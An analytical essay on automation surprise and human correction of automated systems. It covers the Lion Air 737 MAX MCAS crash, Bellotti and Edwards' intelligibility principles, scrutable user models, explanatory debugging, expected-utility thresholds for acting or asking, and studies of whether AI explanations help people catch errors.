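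Researchers still disagree about what happens when automation surprises people. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts a model that focuses on the individual's thinking with one in which people make sense of events together and with the help of their equipment. Data from *Models of automation surprise*, a field study that compared the two, fitted the second model. If that model is right, a better display would help partly by giving the crew something to discuss.

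### A false reading on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) retracted. MCAS brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, if the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

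*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it the year before. The aircraft's computers checked the sensor's circuits for faults, but a sensor can be miscalibrated even when its circuits work.

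That evening, a crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, started at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain compared his instruments with the first officer's and the standby set, and concluded that his own were wrong. He gave control to the first officer, but the nose kept dropping. After 12 MCAS activations and about three minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the nose-down movement returned, so he disconnected it again and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

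His override worked, but the false reading remained and nobody on board had identified it. In the maintenance log, he reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light about the feel of the controls had come on. He left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. In a separate safety report, he blamed the speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser, and suspected that the difference in speed readings had caused it to run the wrong way. The engineer in Jakarta flushed parts of the system that measures speed and altitude, then released the aircraft to fly.

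The next morning, the aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again, and the pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked air traffic control for both. When the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps again, and extending them made MCAS inactive, but within three minutes they were back up. The voice recorder captured no discussion of this. The manuals didn't mention MCAS, so neither pilot had any reason to know that extending the flaps kept it inactive.

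KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations over about the next five minutes, each followed by nose-up trim from a switch on the control wheel. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for and then reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain then asked him to take over without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed, much as the autopilot in Norman's example compensated silently until someone else had to take control.

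The first officer pulled hard on the column but trimmed too little. One eight-second activation moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and his one-second correction restored only 0.1 units. About a minute after he took control, the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board.

### What the crew could see, override and correct

The false sensor reading started the trouble, but MCAS also relied on an assumption about the pilots and on the limits Boeing had given it. The table separates these three parts of the system's understanding.

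| | What MCAS acted on | What the crew could see | What they could override | What they could not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | An angle of attack about 21 degrees too high | A stall warning and disagreements in speed and altitude, but no angle reading | They could fly by the first officer's instruments | The reading that MCAS used |
| Pilots' wishes | An assumption that pilots who used the trim switch had fully restored the trim | The nose dropping again after each correction | They could trim again, for longer | The assumption that restarted MCAS |
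| Functions and permissions | Permission to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, repeatedly | A trim wheel turning beside them, perhaps inaudible over the stick shaker | They could cut power to the stabiliser motor | The limit on each movement or the number of repeats |

Much of the harm came from the assumption about trimming. Each time a pilot used the switch, MCAS reset and waited five seconds. If the reading was still too high, it moved the stabiliser again from wherever the pilot had left it, so a series of short corrections could leave the nose lower each time. Two full activations without correction were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Pulling back on the column had interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS.

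Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of movement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but didn't update every safety document. According to KNKT, even specialists at the US Federal Aviation Administration may therefore not have known about the change. Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation went only to the original 0.6-degree limit and didn't include a false sensor reading.

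The cockpit was supposed to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two sensors differed by at least ten degrees for ten seconds. On the MAX, a software mistake made the message work only for the roughly 20 per cent of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Lion Air had not bought it. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

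### Would better sensors or training have been enough?

Boeing's changes after the crash are good evidence that the crew didn't need to see more. Boeing redesigned MCAS to activate only if both sensors agreed, act only once in response to a false reading, and never move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to override with the control column. These changes would probably have saved flight 610 even if the pilots had never heard of MCAS.

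More reliable sensors alone would have offered less protection. KNKT reports 25 stick shaker activations on 737s, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours over 17 years. At that rate, about one per ten million hours, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year would still have about one activation a year.

Comparing two sensors also has a limit, because a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. MCAS can stay off if its sensors disagree, since the pilots can fly without it. But a pump with two conflicting blood pressure readings can't safely stop the drug, so a nurse has to see both readings and find out which is right.

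There is also evidence that better training would have helped. The first officer's record included several comments about difficulty handling the aircraft, and the captain's included advice to improve teamwork. The previous evening's crew controlled the same fault with the same displays. But they knew about the sensor replacement and had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed that the aircraft was diving. Even so, they needed more than three minutes to find the remedy, whereas Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds. The relevant checklist was for a runaway stabiliser, which normally moves continuously, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and paused when the pilots trimmed.

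After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin telling pilots to use that checklist if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after a similar false reading. All 157 people on board died, according to slides published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings indicates that this crew did use the cutout switches, but then found that trimming by hand didn't work.

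A visible warning would have had its best chance of helping flight 610 on the ground the night before. KNKT thinks the previous crew would most likely have reported an "AOA DISAGREE" message if one had appeared. The maintenance procedure for that message required an engineer to check the angle readings, which would have exposed the bad sensor. The procedures for speed and altitude disagreements did not require this check, so the engineer in Jakarta could have followed them perfectly and still missed the fault.

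The benefit is less certain in the air. The checklist for the message required no action from the pilots, who already had several warnings to deal with. Molloy notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) that KNKT identified nine contributing factors, and one accident can't show how much difference any one of them made. Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who know how an accident ended can easily pick out the crucial clue, which is much harder for a crew facing many signals at once.

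Even if a display had clearly shown the false reading, the pilots would have had no way to reject it while keeping the rest of the system. The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. Woods and Sarter make the more general point that people who can see what is wrong with a machine's solution may still have no way to influence it except by taking over completely.

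## What should a system show, and what should people be able to correct?

Several researchers in human-computer interaction think people should be able to correct an automated system's understanding without having to take over completely. Their combined argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An automated system acts on what it represents about the world, the user's wishes and its own functions.
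2. Some of this will be wrong in ways that designers did not foresee and sensors cannot detect.
3. The person responsible for the result often has the missing information.
4. Overriding one action leaves the error in place, where it can spoil the next action too.
5. The system should therefore show its understanding where it is likely to be wrong, and let people correct it.

The conclusion calls for correctability, the user's ability to change the system's understanding and not only to override one output.

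A system acts on some representation of its situation. For example, a pump can't choose a dose without a value for the pressure and a target. But people can't always see or change that representation. A thermostat stores the desired temperature as one number, whereas a language model has no single entry for "this doctor wants a higher pressure". Designers can display the text and data the model received and any notes it saved, but these are only part of what produced its answer.

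### What a thermostat cannot measure

In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wrote about context-aware systems, which sense people's surroundings and adjust to them. One example is an office that forwards your calls to whichever room you are in.

They explain the problem using a simpler device, an air conditioner. It can measure a room's temperature but can't determine whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it. A woman who has just come back from a run may find her usual setting too warm, so she turns it down. The thermostat displays the temperature it is set to maintain. If the room is stifling and the setting looks reasonable, she can work out that the cooling has failed. If someone hid the thermostat or removed the display, the equipment would work as well as before, but she couldn't tell whether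 the setting was wrong or the machine was broken.

Bellotti and Edwards call systems intelligible if they can represent to their users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are ...". For the pump, that means showing the pressure reading, the sensor it came from and the change in dose.

They thought much of what matters about people could not be detected by any sensor. A system can detect that a manager and her assistant are in the same room, but not what she trusts him with. When Bellotti studied how people manage personal information, many were uncomfortable sharing their notes at all, although other researchers had proposed that people at a conference might like to share theirs automatically.

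The two went too far in predicting that systems relying on clever machine interpretation of simple data were "destined to fail", since language models now infer a good deal about people's relationships and intentions from ordinary messages. But better inference can't supply a fact that never reached the system. If a surgeon tells a nurse in the corridor to keep a patient's pressure low for the next hour, and nobody enters it, the pump's software can't take the instruction into account, however good it is. So the premise holds in a weaker form, that these errors become rarer but some will remain.

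The way engineers structure software can also hide information that a system has. Engineers like to build programs from separate components, so that one component interprets the sensor data and passes only its conclusion to the application. Bellotti and Edwards objected that the application then can't explain the conclusion. Suppose a program starts sharing notes among people at a meeting. A user may want to know whether it selected them by infrared, which needs a clear line of sight, or by radio, which might include someone next door. If the component passes on only a list of names, the application can't show the user which. Designers therefore have to decide, before they build the components, what users will need to see.

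### Four principles

Bellotti and Edwards proposed four principles. A system should inform users of what it can currently do and how it interprets the situation. It should give feedback during and after an action, and also before it, so people can see what will happen if they go ahead. It should disclose who is doing what, especially with private information. And it should give users control over whatever affects them, particularly where people's interests conflict.

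On the ward, a nurse entering a new target pressure would see the expected dose before she confirmed the change. The doctor would see that she had made it, and either of them could reverse it.

A designer can drop one of these rules if, for example, following it would slow the system's response too much, but Bellotti and Edwards want that to be a deliberate decision.

### Nine kinds of explanation

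The principles don't specify how much a system should explain. Lim and Dey, in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (2011), sort explanations by the question each one answers. They built nine types into Laksa, a prototype phone app that estimates whether its owner is free to take a call. It uses the phone's location, movement, surrounding sounds and ringer setting, the owner's calendar, and the caller's identity. The table applies the nine types to a pump whose sensor reads 15 points too high because a porter has raised the bed.

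| Type | What the user wants to know | What the pump could display |
|---|---|---|
| What | The current value | The dose is 4 units and falling |
| Why | The reason for it | The reading is 80, which is above the target of 65 |
| Why not | Why it isn't something else | The dose is not rising because the reading is not below 65 |
| How to | When it would be something else | The dose rises when the reading falls below 65 |
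| What if | The effect of different conditions | With a reading of 60, the dose would rise |
| Inputs | What it depends on | The artery sensor, the target and the dose limits |
| Outputs | Which values are possible | Any dose from 0 to 20 units |
| Certainty | How reliable it is | The signal is clear, but nobody has checked the sensor's height since 6 p.m. |
| Description | What the terms mean | "Reading" means the pressure at the height of the sensor |

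If a nurse asks only why the dose is falling, the system will explain its decision accurately, but she won't learn that the decision is bad. Asking the questions in the rows on certainty and terminology would give her a reason to check at the bedside.

Explanations can be too long, and people can misread them. Lim and Dey had already shortened Laksa's explanations and drawn many of them as pictures, yet the 12 people who tried the app in staged situations still found them too long. Some explanations gave as many as nine reasons, and one participant suggested a limit of three or four. Some participants also misread the explanations. In one scenario, a participant's phone rang loudly in a library because Laksa had wrongly placed her in an office. She looked up the conditions under which she would count as partly available, saw "library" among them, and mistakenly concluded that Laksa had located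 her correctly.

Explanations also changed whom people blamed. Some participants forgave Laksa once they saw how close the library was to the office. Others became harsher because they expected a phone to locate them indoors as precisely as it does outdoors.

People may not open an explanation. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, from the University of Sydney, describes an online course that adapts its pages to each student's answers to a questionnaire. A link at the bottom of each page shows what the program added or removed. Three of the five people who tested the third version needed help to find the link, and a fourth saw the explanation without clicking because of a browser fault. In a trial of the first version, 29 per cent of 113 students explored how the course adapted to them, and 27 per cent of those, about nine people, checked what it had included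 or left out.

These were small studies of people with little at stake. A nurse has more reason to look, but less time. Still, the studies show that putting information in a menu doesn't mean people will see it. Lim and Dey recommend starting with much shorter explanations and giving more detail on request. They also left out some explanations that users couldn't act on, such as what Laksa would infer from a different sound frequency.

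Short explanations on request work well when a person already suspects an error. They do little for an error with no symptoms, such as a dose that climbs for hours while the pressure stays flat. In that case, the pump has to alert the person to the unusual value.

### Who sees the explanation?

The details in an explanation that help people catch a system's mistakes can also reveal too much about someone else. Laksa showed callers their friends' circumstances so that callers could judge whether it was right about a friend's availability. One participant saw that a friend's phone was lying flat and guessed that the friend was probably asleep or eating.

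Hiding the details isn't always the solution, because the system may be collecting them anyway. One of the two Xerox researchers joined a trial of a system that recorded people's activities around their office, and discovered that it had been tracking her before she volunteered. A system at Apple played a sound whenever somebody opened a colleague's shared folders. Some people were disturbed by how often this happened, though colleagues had already been opening their folders before the system added the sound.

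Therefore, although privacy is a good reason to restrict who sees a system's understanding of a person, it is a poor reason to hide it from that person. On the ward, the nurse and doctor need the patient's readings and the reasons for each dose, but a visitor at the bedside doesn't need them.

### When the user is wrong

In *Learner Control* (2001), Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, discusses teaching programs that keep a model of what each student knows. She calls such a model scrutable if the student can see both its contents and the processes that produced them. Researchers use several overlapping terms for this openness. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (2021), Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann drew on 222 papers to distinguish them. In their account, researchers working on intelligibility mostly imagine people asking a system questions,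 while those working on scrutability imagine people examining and controlling what it has recorded about them.

Kay wants students to be able to correct the model as well as read it. They can notice when a program has inferred too much from too little, and programmers are more accountable for what they build when they know that students will look. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, gives the example of Jane, whose electronic newspaper selects stories about films featuring Flipper, the dolphin. Jane should be able to find out that it selects them because she rated several of these films highly and ordered others. Suppose she had ordered them for a nephew. Only she would know that the system had drawn the wrong conclusion about her tastes from an accurate record of her orders.

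But students may overrate themselves, and some will deliberately fill the model with false information. Kay proposes recording where each piece of information came from, so that the program can distinguish what a student said about her algebra from her test results. Kay adds that students can already mislead a program by what they do. In one early teaching game, some players stopped trying to win and made odd moves to see how the program would respond.

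Honest corrections can also be mostly wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse checks 1,000 pressure readings, 20 of them false. She disputes 16 of the false readings and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the 980 accurate ones, which is about 20. Fewer than half of her 36 corrections are right. If better equipment reduces the false readings to five, and she disputes four of those and still about 20 accurate ones, five out of six corrections are wrong. She judges readings as well as before, but a larger share of her corrections are wrong because there are fewer false readings to catch.

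This is a serious problem for any system that accepts corrections without checking them. When the nurse disputes a reading, the pump can prompt for a second measurement with a cuff on the patient's arm, which takes a minute and usually resolves the disagreement. A measurement can't check the doctor's choice of target, because no sensor can show that she wants a different one. Permissions depend on authority, so a nurse may know exactly how large a dose change the pump can make by itself and still not be allowed to raise that limit. The table gives one possible set of rules.

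| | What the pump shows | Who can correct it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The reading, its source and the time of the last sensor check | The nurse | The pump requests a cuff reading and keeps the disputed value on record |
| User's wishes | The target, and whether a doctor chose it or it is the default | The doctor | The pump displays the expected dose, then adopts the new target |
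| Functions and permissions | The largest change it can make without approval | The nurse can lower the limit, but only the doctor can raise it | The pump applies the new limit and records who set it |

Corrections also go out of date. Bellotti and Edwards note that people are very bad at remembering to update what a system records about them, even something as simple as whether they are free to talk. If a nurse tells the pump to subtract 15 points because the bed is up, her correction becomes wrong as soon as someone lowers the bed. A system that accepts corrections should show how old they are and ask whether they still apply.

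### Correcting the cause

Research on control rooms and cockpits led to two related demands. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) want automation to be observable, meaning people can see what it is doing and will do next, and directable, meaning they can easily redirect it when they need to intervene. In the raised-bed example, being able to change the dose isn't enough if the pump keeps using a false reading, so the nurse must also be able to change how it uses that reading.

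Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect caused the same trouble on a smaller scale. Bellotti and Edwards thought it infuriated people more because it was so hard to stop, or to correct when it was wrong, than because it changed their text.

Fixing the cause of an error isn't always worth the effort. If moving a misfiled email takes 10 seconds and fixing the rule that misfiled it takes 60, fixing the rule saves time only if it would otherwise misfile more than six emails. A bad correction to a rule also does more damage than a bad override, because it affects every later email that the rule covers. The case for correctability is therefore strongest when an error keeps recurring and people can easily reverse a correction.

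*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes how people could correct software that learns. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants her colleague Bob's emails about hockey in her sports folder and his emails about their project in the project folder. If she moves one of his hockey emails to the sports folder, she corrects the output but doesn't give her reason, so the program may learn that all of Bob's emails belong there.

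In explanatory debugging, the program displays its reasons and the user edits them. Three of the principles are that the explanation should be sound, complete and not overwhelming. A sound explanation describes how the program really works, not a simplified substitute, and a complete one includes everything important that the program uses. Trying not to overwhelm people conflicts with both of these goals. Describing a neural network as if it were a short list of rules makes the explanation less sound, and showing only the ten most important of 10,000 factors makes it less complete.

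Kulesza and colleagues avoided much of the conflict by choosing a simple program. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorts messages into two folders by counting words. The probability it gives to a word in a folder is

(*v* + *n*) / (*V* + *N*),

where *n* is how often the word has appeared in that folder's training messages and *N* is the total for all words. The number *v* is a small allowance, normally 1, that stops an unseen word from having a probability of zero, and *V* is the sum of these allowances. EluciDebug starts with only ten words, because adding up to 40 more didn't make it more accurate. It shows every word as a bar, and the user can add words, remove them, or drag a bar higher to make a word count for more.

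The other four principles are about correction. It should be actionable, so people make the change in the explanation itself, as they do with the bars. It should be reversible, because users sometimes make the predictions worse. EluciDebug therefore has an unlimited undo button. The program should always honour feedback, since people stop giving it to a system that seems to ignore them. It should also show small changes, so people can see what each correction did. EluciDebug marks rising and falling confidence with arrows and puts a grey background behind any message that has switched folders.

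Dragging a bar raises the allowance *v*, but the user's correction would gradually lose its effect if *v* then stayed fixed. Suppose "playoff" has appeared twice in hockey messages and the user's change sets *v* to 8. Once the word has appeared 200 times, an allowance of 8 would make almost no difference. EluciDebug therefore raises *v* in proportion to the word's count, here to 800.

In an experiment, people who used EluciDebug understood the program better, and improved it more with each correction, than people who could only relabel messages. But a company that wants the accuracy of a large neural network can't also have a model with ten editable words. It can still let people see and edit particular facts and instructions the network receives, though an edit may not change the output as directly as dragging a bar does.

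When a nurse disputes a reading, a pump could acknowledge the correction, show what it will check and report the result, but it also shouldn't accept every correction automatically. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues describe how people who work together may similarly confirm that they received a signal and repeat back what they took it to mean.

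### Decisions too fast to follow

A pump that adjusts the dose every second makes 43,200 adjustments in a 12-hour night, far more than a nurse could review. All of them depend on a few things that seldom change, such as the choice of sensor, its height, the target and the dose limits. A nurse can check these in a minute or two at the start of her shift, and a single correction improves thousands of later adjustments.

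Relying on people to correct the system doesn't work when a value becomes wrong and causes harm within seconds. Designers then need automatic protection, such as a second sensor or a limit on how far the system can act before someone intervenes. Bellotti and Edwards accept response time as a reason to set a principle aside. But the system can still show its understanding before and after the dangerous moment. On the 737 MAX, the best chance to correct the false reading came on the ground, the night before the crash.

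### When to act, ask or do nothing

A slower system can let a person correct it before it acts, but constant questions would cancel out the benefit of automation. Bellotti and Edwards propose that the system's behavior should depend on how much doubt there is about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system should act and offer an easy way to correct the result. If the doubt is significant, it should ask the user to confirm the action first. If it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice of actions. They argue that much of the frustration with AutoCorrect arises because it uses only the first approach.

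They don't say how much doubt counts as slight. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz had already shown how to calculate it. He describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked her whether she did, or opened her calendar with the details filled in.

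The calculation uses expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, then

EU(act) = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted),

where *u* is the value of each outcome. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the system should choose whichever option has the highest expected utility.

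Suppose, with invented figures, that an email program guesses the right folder with probability *p*. If it does nothing, the user files the email herself, which counts as zero. Correct filing saves her 5 seconds. A question costs her 3 seconds whether or not the guess is right. A wrong filing that she doesn't notice costs 60 seconds on average, because she has to hunt for the email later. In seconds saved,

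EU(act) = 5*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

EU(ask) = 5*p* − 3

EU(nothing) = 0.

Asking is better than doing nothing when 5*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be above 0.60. Acting is better than asking when the expected time lost to an error, 60(1 − *p*), is less than the 3 seconds a question takes, so *p* must be above 0.95.

Now suppose the program shows where it put each email, so the user sees any error at once and undoes it in 10 seconds. Acting is then better than asking when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 3, which lowers the threshold for *p* to 0.70.

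| Probability that the guess is right | Do nothing | Ask | Act, errors hidden | Act, errors visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.5 | −27.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.0 | −8.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

"Slight doubt" therefore means less than 5 per cent when errors are hidden and less than 30 per cent when people can see and undo them. The program can do more by itself when its errors are visible and correctable. It can move between levels 1, 5 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale from one email to the next.

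Showing users what a system has done also takes up their time. If reading a notice about each filed email takes half a second, and catching a misfiled one saves 50 seconds, then at an error rate of 2 per cent the notice is worth showing only if the user catches at least half the errors. If only one email in 200 is misfiled, the notice isn't worth showing even if she catches every error. A hospital would have to give errors more weight, because a wrong dose does far more harm than a lost email.

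The thresholds also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a hurried user loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers it. If a question in the email example took 6 seconds, that would be longer than correct filing saves, so the program should never ask.

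LookOut made bad guesses less disruptive in several ways. If the user ignored a question, it went away by itself. If the program couldn't tell which day an email meant, it opened the relevant week and left the rest to the user. It also waited longer before offering help with a long email, because people took longer to read one. Users could correct the program's assumptions about the value of their time and attention by changing the values in the calculation or setting the thresholds themselves.

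This depends on good estimates. Suppose the email program's confidence is 0.97 but it is right only 90 per cent of the time. It files without asking and loses the user 1.5 seconds per email, when asking would have saved her 1.5 seconds.

The calculation also assumes that people answer the question correctly. Suppose the user is used to good guesses and approves half of the wrong ones without noticing. Asking then costs another 30 seconds for each wrong guess, so its expected utility is

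5*p* − 3 − 30(1 − *p*).

Asking is better than doing nothing only when *p* is above 0.94, but acting is better than asking whenever *p* is above 0.90, so asking is no longer the best choice at any probability.

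## Does seeing a system's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

If people approve half of a system's wrong guesses without noticing the errors, asking for their approval achieves little. They might catch more errors if they could see the reasoning behind each guess. Researchers have mostly tested this with displays that people can read but not change, and the results depend heavily on what the display shows.

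### A possible free lunch

Wickens accepts that people tend to handle failures worse as automation does more, but he thinks better displays could reduce the harm. In slides for a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) asks whether transparency could be a "free lunch". By transparency he means explaining what the automation is doing and why, and clearly displaying the raw data it uses. Automating less can also keep people involved, but it loses some of the benefit in normal work. A good display might improve people's response to failures without that loss.

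His evidence comes from Fitri Trapsilawati's doctoral research in Singapore, with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A computer aid recommended ways to keep two aircraft apart, such as having one climb. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one of them too close to a third aircraft. A normal radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes altitude conflicts hard to see, so half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side.

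Participants without the side view did much worse at this first failure than in routine work. Performance dropped far less among those who had it, and they did slightly better in routine work too. They also answered questions about the traffic more accurately. These results are encouraging, but each person can meet a first failure only once, so 48 people provide few data points. Wickens reports performance and situation awareness but not workload, so the side view may have made the task more demanding.

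The side view showed altitudes, and controllers could see the third aircraft for themselves. It didn't explain why the aid had recommended a climb, so the experiment is better evidence for showing people the state of the world than for showing them a system's reasoning. On the ward, the equivalent would be a display of the sensor's height next to the height of the patient's heart, rather than an explanation of why the pump had cut the dose.

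### Too much to read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what happens when people can see exactly how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula behind it. In its simplest version, the formula was

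price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

The formula worked well for ordinary apartments. But one test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The cause of the error was visible on the screen to anyone who was shown the formula.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula corrected this overestimate less than those who didn't (*p* = .003). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result. People who saw the two-factor formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they had understood it, but they didn't use that understanding to question the price.

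The researchers suspected that people were so busy with the numbers in the formula that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual. Anchoring might also have contributed. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who guessed it accurately may have stayed close to that figure. But in a later experiment without this step, people who saw the formula still corrected the error less than those who didn't, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

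Two changes removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula, but seeing it still didn't help people catch the mistake. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's error about as much as those who didn't. In the fourth, with 800 people, some were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the error more than people who weren't warned, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

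The warning also requires a person or another program to recognise the unusual case. If the pump could detect that a porter had raised the bed, it could correct the reading itself. Deciding first is useful more widely, and recent research with language models gives it some support. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a model's answers. People whose work contained less of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after checking the answer. However, they may have been more careful people to begin with. Deciding first is also not always practical, because a nurse can't estimate a dose in advance every time a pump adjusts it.

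Another remedy is to show less information. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a display for social workers in a Colorado county who decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. A model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, using 461 factors such as the child's age and any past reports. The display listed how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. After users complained that the list was too long, the team showed only ten factors by default and the rest on request. The team didn't measure whether this led to better decisions.

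A tidier layout may not help either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people answers from GPT-5 in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its solution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers put a single error into some of the answers. Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but plain steps better helped them notice and locate errors. With some of the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often. The study was small and its problems had only about four steps each, but it is a reason not to choose a format just because users like it.

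### Explanations that persuade

A short explanation can still mislead people by making a wrong answer more convincing. Early studies often didn't reveal this problem because they used AI systems that were much more accurate than the people they advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people judged 51.1 per cent of reviews correctly on their own and 74.6 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone judged 87.0 per cent correctly. Any explanation that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their results, even if it didn't help them judge when to agree.

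On a task with two possible answers, suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. An explanation raises people's acceptance of right advice by *R* percentage points and of wrong advice by *W* points. Their accuracy then changes by

*a* × *R* − (1 − *a*) × *W*.

If *R* and *W* are both 10, people are no better at telling good advice from bad, but their accuracy still rises by 7.4 points if the AI is right 87 per cent of the time. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't change.

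*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) made the test fairer by choosing questions on which people and the AI were similarly accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer.

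On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

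Overall accuracy can hide this harm. When the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, accepting one percentage point more of its right advice offsets accepting about five points more of its wrong advice. If a pump is nearly always right, an explanation could make nurses much worse at catching its failures while barely changing their overall accuracy.

Recent studies have tested the long reasoning that language models can write before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The last column in the table is the gap between the first two, and would be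 100 if people judged every answer correctly.

| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

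All four explanations widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. These figures don't support a claim as strong as Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument fits their account best, since it was the only explanation that raised acceptance of wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with the two-sided arguments, and that matters most when mistakes are serious. But with 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of seven points.

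The tone of an explanation can also affect whether people report its mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about a moral situation and report whether it contained an error. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 40 per cent, which would cut a detection rate of 69 per cent to about 58. People's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (0.82), and those who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error.

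### Confidence, counterarguments and sources

A common proposal is to show people how sure the system is. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But no group saw the answer without the confidence, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from showing the confidence. According to Palod and colleagues, an earlier study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. A score of 80 per cent means that one answer in five is wrong, but people can't tell from the score which one it is.

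Confidence can also be misplaced, as with the raised bed, where the pump gets a clear signal but a false reading.

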